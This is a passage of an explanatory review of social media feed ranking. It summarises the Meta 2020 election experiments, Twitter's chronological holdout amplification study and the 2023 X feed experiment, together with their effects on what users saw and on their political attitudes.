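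The optimization view also plausibly explains the same events. MSI was itself meant to be a better metric, and Facebook adopted it in the name of well-being after a large survey. Comments may well have been a fair sign of friendship until publishers and political parties began trying to provoke them. Peretti complained that the new ranking did not reward meaningful interactions at all, and Backstrom defended it by saying that people will find ways to exploit "any optimization". If Backstrom is right, a replacement for MSI would have worked for a while and then needed replacing too.

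Facebook could have tested these explanations against each other, because it surveyed users about what they found meaningful before the launch and about their feeds afterward. If users already found heavily commented posts no more meaningful than other posts in 2017, the metric was wrong from the beginning. If they found them more meaningful in 2017 but the difference shrank during 2018 and 2019, as posters learned what ranked well, optimizing for a reasonable metric made it less accurate. The comparison would have to treat friends' posts separately from those of publishers and political parties, because friends had much less reason to write posts that would rank well.

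## What happened when ranking was switched off on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Unlike the 2018 change, an experiment during the 2020 US presidential election tested ranking itself. Seventeen outside academics worked with researchers at Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. The chronological feed substantially changed what people saw, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes.

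### Three months of newest posts first

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied adult Facebook and Instagram users who had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds. There were about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen part of each sample saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed. The researchers surveyed participants up to five times and weighted the answers to make the samples more like the platforms' users as a whole.

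The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists them. They expected the chronological feed to reduce both affective polarization and polarization over policy issues. They also expected people using it to know less about the campaign and take less part in it.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. Iyer puts the drop in time spent at 73%, but this looks like a misreading. In the same primer's account of a companion experiment, 73% is how much more time the control group spent on Facebook than the average monthly user. Some of the lost time went to rival platforms. Over the whole study, participants spent 2.19 hours (36%) more on TikTok and 5.63 hours (20%) more on YouTube.

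The mix of posts on Facebook also changed. The approximate shares below come from Cunningham (2023), who compiled the results in a blog post soon after publication, and the rest come from Iyer and the paper's abstract.

| Share of what Facebook users saw | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that share the user's politics | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Sources with opposing politics | 20.7% | 18.7% |
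| Political content | about 14% | higher |
| Untrustworthy sources | about 3% | higher by more than two thirds |
| Uncivil content | about 3% | lower by almost half |

On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by roughly two percentage points and reduced the share of uncivil content by about one and a half points. Untrustworthy content also increased on Instagram, but Iyer describes that change as not statistically significant.

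A likely reason for the split is that Facebook's ranking promoted posts that drew comments, as quarrels do, while separate rules demoted sources that repeatedly posted false claims. A chronological feed removes both effects. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because the team switched off all of the ranking at once.

None of the attitudes changed by a statistically significant amount. Cunningham puts the 95% confidence interval for affective polarization at about 0.03 SD either side of the estimate. The intervals for other outcomes, such as views on policy issues and reported turnout, were about as wide. Guess and colleagues calculated that on each platform they could detect an effect on affective polarization of 0.032 SD or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. An effect of 0.032 SD would move the average person from the middle of the comparison group to about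 its 51st percentile.

Cunningham argues that a result like this is compatible with social media having a large effect overall. The researchers changed each participant's feed but not those of their friends and family, and averaged survey answers collected after about six weeks. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. Twenty times 0.03 SD is 0.6 SD. Affective polarization in the US grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years, or about 0.4 SD in 15 years at the average rate, so an effect of 0.6 SD could account for all the growth since social media became common.

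The multiplier is a guess, though, and Cunningham doubts that social media was the main cause. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries show no consistent upward trend. Ranking may also have already shaped people's views before anyone switched it off, a possibility that Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* mentions in describing a later experiment on X.

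### Three companion experiments

The same project ran three other experiments in the same months, but only the chronological feed experiment removed ranking while people kept using the feed.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Ranked feed? | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Newest posts first | No | Not significant, under 0.03 SD |
| No reshares | Removed all reshared posts | Yes | Not significant, under 0.03 SD |
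| Fewer like-minded sources | Demoted posts from friends, pages and groups with the user's politics | Yes | Not significant, under 0.03 SD |
| Deactivation | Paid people to leave the platform | No feed at all | −0.031 SD (Facebook) and −0.030 SD (Instagram), not significant after correction |

The figures for what the control group saw on Facebook are the same in the first three experiments, which suggests that they shared one control group. If so, their null results are not independent, because a chance quirk in that group would affect all three.

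About 23,000 Facebook users took part in an experiment on **removing reshares**. Facebook's own staff had suspected after 2018 that reshared posts carry much of the worst material. Without reshares, people saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan news links. Iyer reports that untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5% of what people saw, but these figures probably describe all political news. Cunningham's table gives political news a share close to 6.2%, and untrustworthy sources about half that.

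Time on Facebook fell by about 5%, from 73% above the average user's to 64% above it. Polarization did not measurably change. News knowledge fell by 0.07 SD, because more reshared posts come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. A platform that removed reshares to limit false claims would also remove a good deal of accurate news.

**Showing less from like-minded sources** tested the "echo chamber" idea that people become more extreme by hearing mostly from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used a Facebook classifier that estimates each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). For the treated users among 23,377 participants, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side, including nonpolitical posts. The researchers chose the strongest demotion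 that would not leave some feeds nearly empty.

On a typical day, a treated participant saw 92 posts from like-minded sources out of 255, while a control participant saw 143 out of 267. The like-minded share fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources with opposing politics rose by about 7 points, and the share from sources in the middle by about 10. The share of uncivil posts also fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81%.

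Treated participants partly made up for the change, and were more likely than the control group to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they saw. Kalra found something similar in India, where users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts that remained in their feeds.

The researchers tested eight political attitudes and beliefs, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. They could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. They also checked 272 combinations of outcome and subgroup, with subgroups defined by traits such as ideology and digital literacy, and found no significant effects after correcting for the number of tests. A separate check found no difference by how long people had been on Facebook. This is weak evidence against the idea that earlier use had already caused the harm, because few Americans were new to Facebook in 2020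 and Nyhan and colleagues say they cannot capture effects that build up over years. They add that seeing more content from one's own side might increase polarization even if seeing less does not reduce it.

**Paying people to leave** the platforms removed far more than ranking. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay away for one week, so that both groups experienced deactivating. The study therefore compares five weeks with the platform to five weeks without it.

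Most people in the treated group stayed off the platform as agreed. On a given day 15–20% of them logged in, compared with about 90% normally, and the researchers scaled up their estimates to account for those who came back. People who left Facebook spent about a quarter of the freed time on other social media and news apps. Their political participation fell by 0.167 SD, mostly because they posted about politics less and signed fewer online petitions. They knew less about recent news and may also have believed fewer false stories, though the result for false stories was not significant after correction.

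Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.062 SD to almost exactly zero. Taken alone, this result just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was no longer significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for testing many outcomes. They cite an estimate that affective polarization in the US has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the reduction, if real, would undo about a year and a half of growth.

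People who left Facebook for five weeks lost its ranking along with everything else on the platform, and their hostility to the other party fell by at most 0.06 SD. This gives a rough upper limit on how much ranking contributed to that hostility. Ranking could have contributed more only if something else on Facebook reduced hostility, or if the places people went instead were just as polarizing. The five-week result is also weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

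The earlier American deactivation experiment, from 2018, found that leaving Facebook made people less polarized. Cunningham thinks researchers have read too much into this result. The largest change in the experiment's polarization index came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. The question measures people's exposure to news more than their feelings. Without it, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant.

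### Emergency changes to the ranked feed

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used in late 2020, which was not its usual one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed during the experiment to limit false claims about voter fraud. The 2023 paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

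Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset to count views of links to more than a thousand news outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was around 24% lower than before. Press statements, such as one from University College Dublin, gave the figure as "at least 24%". Both figures are before-and-after estimates, so other events around the election could have affected them.

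In the original experiment, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower with ranking than without it. Suppose that the emergency changes cut this share by 24% in the ranked feed from election day onwards, which covers 51 of the study's 91 days, and had no effect on the chronological feed. Under ordinary ranking, the share would then have been about 32% lower than in the chronological feed, or 22% lower if the cut had applied on all 91 days. Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by much less than the paper reported. These estimates are approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

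The dates of the changes are also uncertain. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write, which describes 12 of the 63 changes. One change reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that the post was hate speech or incitement. A post with an estimated probability of 60% would lose 60% of its distribution. Facebook withdrew this change in early December and restored it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another change demoted posts containing phrases about voter fraud, and Facebook dropped it on 30 November. Some of the changes therefore ended while the experiment was still running.

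Other moderation measures may have begun before election day. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same project, counted how often users saw each post. Exposure to misinformation generally fell in periods of intense moderation, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Lazer told Northeastern University that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects", and that misinformation sharing was unlikely to have plunged on its own just before the election. He also said that nobody could tell which of the measures mattered.

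This affects the polarization result too. If Facebook was limiting incitement and fraud claims, the control group had a calmer feed than usual for part of the study, so switching off ranking removed less harm than it would have in an ordinary year. But the ranked feed still contained nearly twice as much uncivil content as the chronological one, and the difference had no detectable effect on how people felt about the other party.

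In their reply, Guess and colleagues accepted that their results apply to the ranking Facebook used during the study and stood by their conclusions. They noted that the original paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, as Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports. This is a fair defence of the paper's wording, but it does little to justify using the paper as evidence about Facebook's ranking in general. *Science*, which had published the study, printed the critique alongside *Context matters in social media*, an editorial by its editors, Thorp and Vinson (2024). The editors wanted to attach a more prominent caveat to the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

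### How much influence Meta had

Meta funded the research, and some of its employees were among the authors. Under the agreement, Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy, or feasibility reasons, and it could not block publication. The academic lead authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and took no pay from the company.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the project's appointed independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda". As an example, he says in the university's *Does social media polarize voters?* that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. The order of publication can affect the public's first impression of the project, though not the results. Wagner also told Thorp that the researchers had not discussed the emergency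 changes much among themselves, although Facebook had announced them publicly. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

A later dispute concerns the measurements. *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025) rejected the claim that the project gave Meta control over how its variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objected that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers produce findings that others cannot replicate. Both points can be true, because Nyhan and colleagues ran their own analysis but used Facebook's software to decide who was conservative and which posts were uncivil. The attitude results depend less on this software because they come from survey answers.

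None of this is evidence that Meta tampered with the data. The emergency changes are the more serious problem, because they affected the comparison and outsiders still lack a full list of the changes and their dates.

### Facebook's earlier test of its own

Facebook had already tested switching ranking off in February 2018, when one of its researchers all but disabled it for 0.05% of users. Kantrowitz (2021) made the test public in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, after seeing a leaked internal report. The report appears to be the analysis that Eckles described to the US Senate.

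Engagement dropped significantly and people hid 50% more posts, according to the passage quoted in Birchtree's *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline, Facebook Made More Money*. Posts from Facebook groups rose to the top of the feed, probably because busy groups constantly produce new ones. The extra revenue that Eckles mentioned may have come from people seeing more adverts as they scrolled further to find friends' posts.

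The 2018 test agrees with the 2020 experiment on engagement but not on time. Without ranking, users spent more time on Facebook in 2018 and much less in 2020. This may be because people search harder at first and give up later, as Eckles suspected they might. The 2020 participants were also unusually heavy users who had agreed to take part, and Facebook had changed its ranking formula several times between the two tests.

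The increase in hidden posts, by contrast, fits the rise in untrustworthy content in 2020. The published accounts of the 2018 test do not mention political attitudes.

### What the results say about each view

Removing a ranking system built largely on predicted engagement nearly halved uncivil content on Facebook, as people who blame the engagement metric would expect. They can also explain the increase in untrustworthy content, because Facebook's ranking demoted unreliable sources, and those demotions are the kind of non-engagement signal they want platforms to use. The attitude results are harder for them to explain. If engagement ranking was making established users more hostile in 2020, three months without it should have had some effect, but any effect was probably smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations.

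The view that optimization does harm whatever the metric makes the same prediction about attitudes, so the null result counts equally against it. The content results are harder to reconcile with this view. If selecting posts to raise a score were harmful in itself, a feed with no score should have been better on most measures, yet it was clearly worse on one. A defender could answer that a chronological feed also rewards gaming, since anyone can reach more people by posting more often. None of the four experiments compared two strengths of optimization, or two versions of a general ranking goal, such as comments and survey answers, so they can't show which explanation is right.

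The unchanged attitudes fit the view that users and their networks matter more than ranking, and so does the mix of sources people saw. Facebook users saw 2.6 posts from like-minded sources for each post from the other side, both with and without ranking. Ranking had reduced the share of posts from sources in the middle, but the imbalance between the two sides was already present in whom people followed. Earlier ranking may have influenced those choices, as Milli and colleagues point out for Twitter. A strong version of this view, in which ranking merely rearranges what users would have seen anyway, also cannot explain the large changes in uncivil and untrustworthy content.

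These conclusions are about politics. The published attitude results do not cover mood or satisfaction with the feed, so they would not show any reduction in harm of that kind.

### Feeds since 2020

These figures describe platforms that have since changed a great deal. The share of untrustworthy news on Facebook rose again in March 2021, when the emergency changes ended. The company began showing less political content early that year, as Michigan Public (2023) reports, and stopped recommending political groups. It blocked news in Canada in 2023 and closed its News tab in 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. By the time the experiments were published, Facebook also let anyone choose a chronological feed of friends' posts, as Fortune (2023) noted.

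Instagram may have changed more. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, notes that it moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok, and calls the 2020 study "already historical". Switching to a chronological feed of followed accounts would now remove many more recommended posts, so repeating the experiment there would test a much larger change than Guess and colleagues did.

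## What ranking added on Twitter, and what switching it on did on X

Twitter had been running a longer version of the same comparison since 2016, when it introduced ranking but kept a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological feed. By 2020, nearly 2 million accounts in that group were active on a typical day. Twitter's researchers used them to measure which politicians and news outlets gained an audience from ranking, but not how ranking affected readers. An experiment on X in 2023 studied those effects, and it also switched ranking on for people who had been using X without it, which the Meta project never did.

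### Twitter's unranked 1%

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the unranked accounts with a random 4% that had the normal ranked feed. There were 11.6 million accounts without ranking and 46.5 million with it, including dormant accounts, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. The ranked feed ordered tweets partly by predicted engagement and included some from accounts the user didn't follow, such as tweets liked by someone the user did follow.

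The team measured amplification by counting people, not views. A set of tweets reaches a user on a given day if at least one of them stays half visible on her screen for half a second. The formula is:

amplification = [(ranked users reached + 1) ÷ (4 × unranked users reached + 4) − 1] × 100%

The 4 accounts for the ranked group being four times as large, and the small added numbers prevent division by zero. If a party's tweets reach 10,000 ranked users and 2,000 unranked ones in a day, the amplification is 25%, because 10,000 is 25% more than four times 2,000, or 8,000. At 0%, ranked and unranked users are equally likely to see the party's tweets, and at 100%, ranked users are twice as likely to see them.

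Huszár and colleagues found 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the US, Japan, the UK, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They measured each party's reach in its own country from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking amplified all the major parties, some by more than 200%. In every country except Germany, it amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one.

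The gap was widest in Canada (43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives) and the UK (112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives). If the two Canadian parties had reached equal numbers of people without ranking, the Conservatives would have reached 87% more people than the Liberals with ranking. In the UK, the Conservatives would have reached 30% more than Labour. Leaving out ministers and their opposition counterparts made little difference.

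These comparisons between parties are more reliable than the absolute figures. The formula counts everyone in each group, including people who did not open Twitter that day. If ranking made people use Twitter more, every party's reach would rise, even if its tweets appeared no higher in the feed.

Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country. It did not consistently favour governing parties over opposition parties.

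The right-wing advantage also disappeared when the team looked at politicians one at a time. Individual amplification ranged from below zero to as much as 400%, but party membership did not predict who gained. The party and individual results can differ because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 people to 200. Without ranking, no audiences overlap. If the first party's politicians both reach the same 200 people with ranking, the party's amplification is 0%. If the second party's politicians reach 400 different people, its amplification is 100%. Ranking may therefore have spread right-wing parties' tweets across a wider range of users without favouring the typical right-wing politician.

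Huszár and colleagues tracked about 100 million tweets that linked to US news articles, and grouped the outlets by political slant using ratings from two organizations. With AllSides' ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-leaning outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones. With Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the most left-wing outlets gained least, at 10.5%, and most of the other groups differed little. The two organizations disagree mainly about left-leaning outlets, many of which Ad Fontes places nearer the centre. The party results are more reliable because nobody disputes which party a legislator belongs to.

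### Why extra reach is not yet harm

In its post about the study, Twitter argued that amplification is "not problematic by default", since every algorithm amplifies something. That claim is convenient for the company, but it is correct within limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that any amplification of openly harmful content, such as incitement to violence, is undesirable. A legislator's tweet about the budget is not harmful in that way, so calling its extra reach a harm requires either a standard of fairness between parties or evidence of how the tweet affected readers. Huszár and colleagues had no evidence about readers.

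The team had planned to study more obviously harmful content, with early hypotheses about abuse, polarization and misinformation. In June 2020 they decided to prioritize politicians and news because better outside data existed for those. Several Twitter departments had to approve the paper before submission, and the team reports that none asked for changes.

The study also could not explain why the right gained more, because the control group had no ranking at all, so the effects of its different parts could not be separated. Parties use Twitter differently, and right-wing politicians may have written tweets that drew more replies and retweets. Comparing left-wing and right-wing tweets with the same predicted engagement could test this. If the right still gained more, something besides engagement would have to account for it.

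People without ranking saw retweets by people who had it, which made the two groups' feeds more alike. Huszár and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the effect of ranking. Some people in the ranked group also switched to seeing the newest tweets first, which would narrow the gap further.

Researchers could also have used the holdout to test the networks view, which requires random assignment from a user's first day. Twitter assigned new accounts to a group when people created them, so some users in the control group never had a ranked home feed, although they still received personalized suggestions of whom to follow. Huszár and colleagues did not survey these users or compare the accounts they followed.

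### An audit from the reader's side

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, studied toxic tweets without Twitter's cooperation. They used a browser extension, installed by 463 volunteers, to record what Twitter showed them, and compared this with what the accounts the volunteers followed had published. A score of 50% means that a type of tweet made up a 50% larger share of the followed accounts' tweets shown to the volunteers than of the tweets those accounts published.

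Tweets containing insults, threats or obscenities made up about 2.2% of the tweets published by followed accounts and about 3.3% of the feed, a 49% higher share. The share of emotionally neutral tweets was 9% lower in the feed. Toxic tweets drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, so Bouchaud and colleagues suspect that ranking by engagement explains the difference. Milli and colleagues' audit, in which users rated the tweets, is consistent with this explanation.

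Other results complicate this explanation. Tweets with the highest reply rates, above 1.67% of views, almost vanished from the feed, with a score of −97%. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter stopped recommending popular tweets to make room for new ones. The way reply rates are calculated may also contribute to the low score, because a tweet that Twitter shows to few people, mostly the author's friends, can easily have a high reply rate. Tweets without likes scored −88%, but a tweet that hardly anyone sees is unlikely to get any.

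Ranking affected political groups differently. Relative to how much the accounts they followed posted, left-wing volunteers saw more from those that shared their politics. The 33 centre-right volunteers saw less from their own side and 88% more from accounts further to the right, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 31% to 168%. About 37% of tweets in the feeds came from accounts the volunteers did not follow. For left-wing volunteers, far-right tweets were roughly four times as common among these as among tweets from followed accounts. For volunteers near the centre, they were nearly twice as common.

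This finding isn't directly comparable with Huszár and colleagues' seemingly opposite result for far-right parties. Huszár and colleagues studied legislators in 2020, while Bouchaud and colleagues studied any account they placed on the far right of French politics, after Elon Musk had bought the company. The baselines differ too. Bouchaud and colleagues compared the feed with everything that followed accounts had published over two weeks, which is far more than anyone with a chronological feed would read. The participants were volunteers who used Twitter on a computer, so they may not be typical. The audit is decent evidence that the feed was more toxic than the posts of the accounts people followed, but not that a chronological feed would have been 49% less toxic.

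### Switching ranking on

By 2023 Twitter users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. They asked which feed each person was using, then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on their assigned feed and returning for a second survey.

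Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, before the experiment, and 1,206 had been using the chronological one. The design therefore contains two experiments. Half of the chronological users switched ranking on, half of the ranked users switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those whose setting the researchers could check were using their assigned feed.

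The table gives intention-to-treat effects in SD. Positive numbers for the political attitudes mean a more conservative position.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
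| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Low well-being | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.12 SD would move the average person to about the 55th percentile. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched ranking on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. Similarly, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who did not. These are noticeable differences after seven weeks, though the interval for the combined measure is wide, at 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

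Noise alone does not explain the lack of an effect from switching ranking off. The published P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD for the combined measure after the switch. If switching ranking off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the estimate should have been about −0.12 SD, well outside that range.

Most of the shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents. Democrats hardly changed, though Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to test subgroups reliably.

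A shift to the right is evidence of political influence. Calling it harm requires a further judgement, such as that a company should not tilt its users' opinions without being asked. The experiment found no effect on the measures of harm that other studies use. Well-being did not change, and for people who switched ranking on, any effect on partisanship and affective polarization was probably smaller than about 0.04 SD.

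### Accounts that people keep following

The researchers had not expected the asymmetry, which was "very surprising at first" according to *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from Hodler's own university, St. Gallen. Their explanation is that people follow new accounts that ranking introduces them to, and those accounts stay in their feed after they turn ranking off.

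To see what ranking added, the team asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both of their feeds. A language model then classified the posts, and the researchers checked its classifications against human judgements.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
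| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The largest political change was that ranking cut posts from news organizations by more than half. It also added posts from activists on both sides. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, though this group, which had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, still saw nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content that Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% of what Republicans and independents saw.

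To see whether people followed the accounts that ranking promoted, the team looked up, with permission, whom 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched ranking on followed more conservative activists than those who did not, by about 0.18 standard deviations, but they did not follow more liberal accounts or news outlets. Among people who started with ranking, switching it off made no detectable difference to whom they followed.

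The new follows probably changed people's chronological feeds too. The share of posts by conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched ranking on than for people who had not. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because few participants used the extension. No such difference existed before the experiment.

This is good evidence that ranking can change whom a person follows, and that the change would still affect their feed if they turned ranking off, but weaker evidence that the followed accounts changed anyone's mind. The ranked feed might have made people more conservative directly, and they might have followed conservative activists as a result. Seven weeks without ranking may also be too short for anyone to abandon an opinion, regardless of whom they follow. Nobody in the experiment turned ranking on and then off, and the researchers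 did not vary follows independently of ranking. An experiment that removed the new follows for a random half of users before switching off ranking would help to separate these explanations.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that persistent follows also help to explain why the attitudes of Meta's users did not change in 2020. That could be right for policy opinions, but it explains the missing effect on affective polarization much less well, because switching ranking on did not increase affective polarization on X. If earlier ranking had made Facebook users more hostile to the other party, it must have done so over more than seven weeks, or in a different way from anything the X experiment detected.

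### People who had chosen a chronological feed

The experiment's main weakness is the comparison between its two halves. The researchers assigned the new feeds at random, but participants had chosen their own starting feeds, so those who had picked the chronological feed may differ from the much larger group who had stayed with X's default.

The two groups differed. Chronological users were about a year and a half older on average, more likely to be white (82% against 77%) and more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%). They also used X more often, and more of them used it for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, and the asymmetry remained. The researchers also used these traits to predict how likely each person was to have started on the chronological feed, and found that people with a high predicted chance did not respond differently from the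 rest.

Neither check covers unmeasured traits. Someone who changes a setting to avoid a platform's recommendations may care more about controlling what she reads, and may react differently when she gets them anyway. The asymmetry would then reflect a difference between two kinds of user, and followed accounts wouldn't be needed to explain it. The rightward shift among chronological users would still be real, but ranking might never have had the same effect on the three quarters of participants who started with it.

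Gauthier and colleagues describe their result as the effect of "initial exposure", which is probably too strong. The ranked feed was the default and people had to choose to leave it, so most of the chronological users had probably seen it before. For them the experiment was a return to ranking, and some may already have been following accounts that ranking had once shown them. If so, a first encounter with ranking could have a larger effect than the one the team measured.

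Dropouts are a smaller concern. About a fifth of those who completed the first survey did not return for the second, and the rate was almost the same in both assigned feeds. The researchers found that the main results remained even under unfavourable assumptions about the dropouts.

### Engagement, ownership or ranking itself

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, attributes the shift to engagement in his comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He argues that X promoted whatever drew attention, which happened to be more conservative content in the US in 2023. In a country where left-wing posts drew more engagement, the same system might move people to the left.

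The ranking code supports the first half of this argument. Twitter published much of it in March 2023, a few months before the experiment. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays an analysis by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. In his analysis, a retweet counted as much as two likes, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to counted as much as 150 likes. Like Facebook's 2018 formula, this rewarded conversation whether or not it was friendly. The code also penalized reported posts heavily. Each report had a weight of about −369, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, from the newsletter helloai.

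Posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed (13,212 against 2,781). This difference is less telling than it seems, because the chronological feed shows the newest posts, which have had less time to collect likes, and a feed that can draw on strangers' posts has many more popular ones to choose from.

Musk's ownership is an alternative explanation. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research says that earlier versions of the code contained preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he says only that these could have influenced users' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues agree that the effects depend on what a platform's owner wants. They ran the experiment after Musk bought Twitter but about a year before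 he publicly endorsed Trump.

The holdout study is the best evidence against attributing everything to Musk, because it shows that Twitter's ranking already favoured mainstream right-wing parties in 2020. It cannot show whether the tilt later grew, because Huszár and colleagues measured how many people politicians reached, while Gauthier and colleagues measured the political mix of individual feeds, and one measure can't be converted into the other. The cause of the loss of news posts is also unclear. News organizations may have drawn too few replies to rank well, or X may have deliberately demoted them.

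Neither study can separate the effects of the metric from those of ranking itself, because nobody varied the weights or how strongly the feed followed them. Someone who believes that any optimized feed does harm would have predicted some harm on X too, but probably not a shift towards one particular party. A specific feature of the system, whether the engagement formula or something the owner added, would better explain a political tilt.

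These results give mixed support to the view that users and their networks matter more than ranking. That view assumes that people choose for themselves which accounts to follow, but seven weeks of ranking on X changed whom they followed. On the other hand, Democrats also saw more conservative posts and their views hardly changed, which suggests that ranking persuaded mainly people who were already inclined to agree.

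### X's ranking since 2023

X no longer uses the system in the form that Gauthier and colleagues tested. On 20 January 2026 it published the code of a new system, built on the design of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk had promised to repeat the release every four weeks. A major update followed on 15 May, according to nisalrenuja's walk-through of the code (2026).

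The 2023 system combined several models with hundreds of hand-designed features. According to helloai, a single model in the May release does most of what those models and features did. But X still ranks posts by predicted engagement.

It is harder to tell whether the feed still favours conservative posts. Wiedemann considers the new code less transparent than it first appears. In the old system, an engineer who wanted to favour one account had to write a rule that others could find. A trained model can learn such a preference from its data, and reading the code will not reveal it.

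Researchers outside X can still test how the feed affects people. Gauthier and colleagues needed no permission from X and paid each participant at most $10, so others could repeat the experiment as long as the platform offers both feeds.

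## What happens when posts are still ranked but for a different goal

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X switched ranking on or off, so they cannot separate the effects of ranking from the effects of its goal. Four other studies come closer by comparing feeds ranked for different goals.

### Ranking by what users say they want

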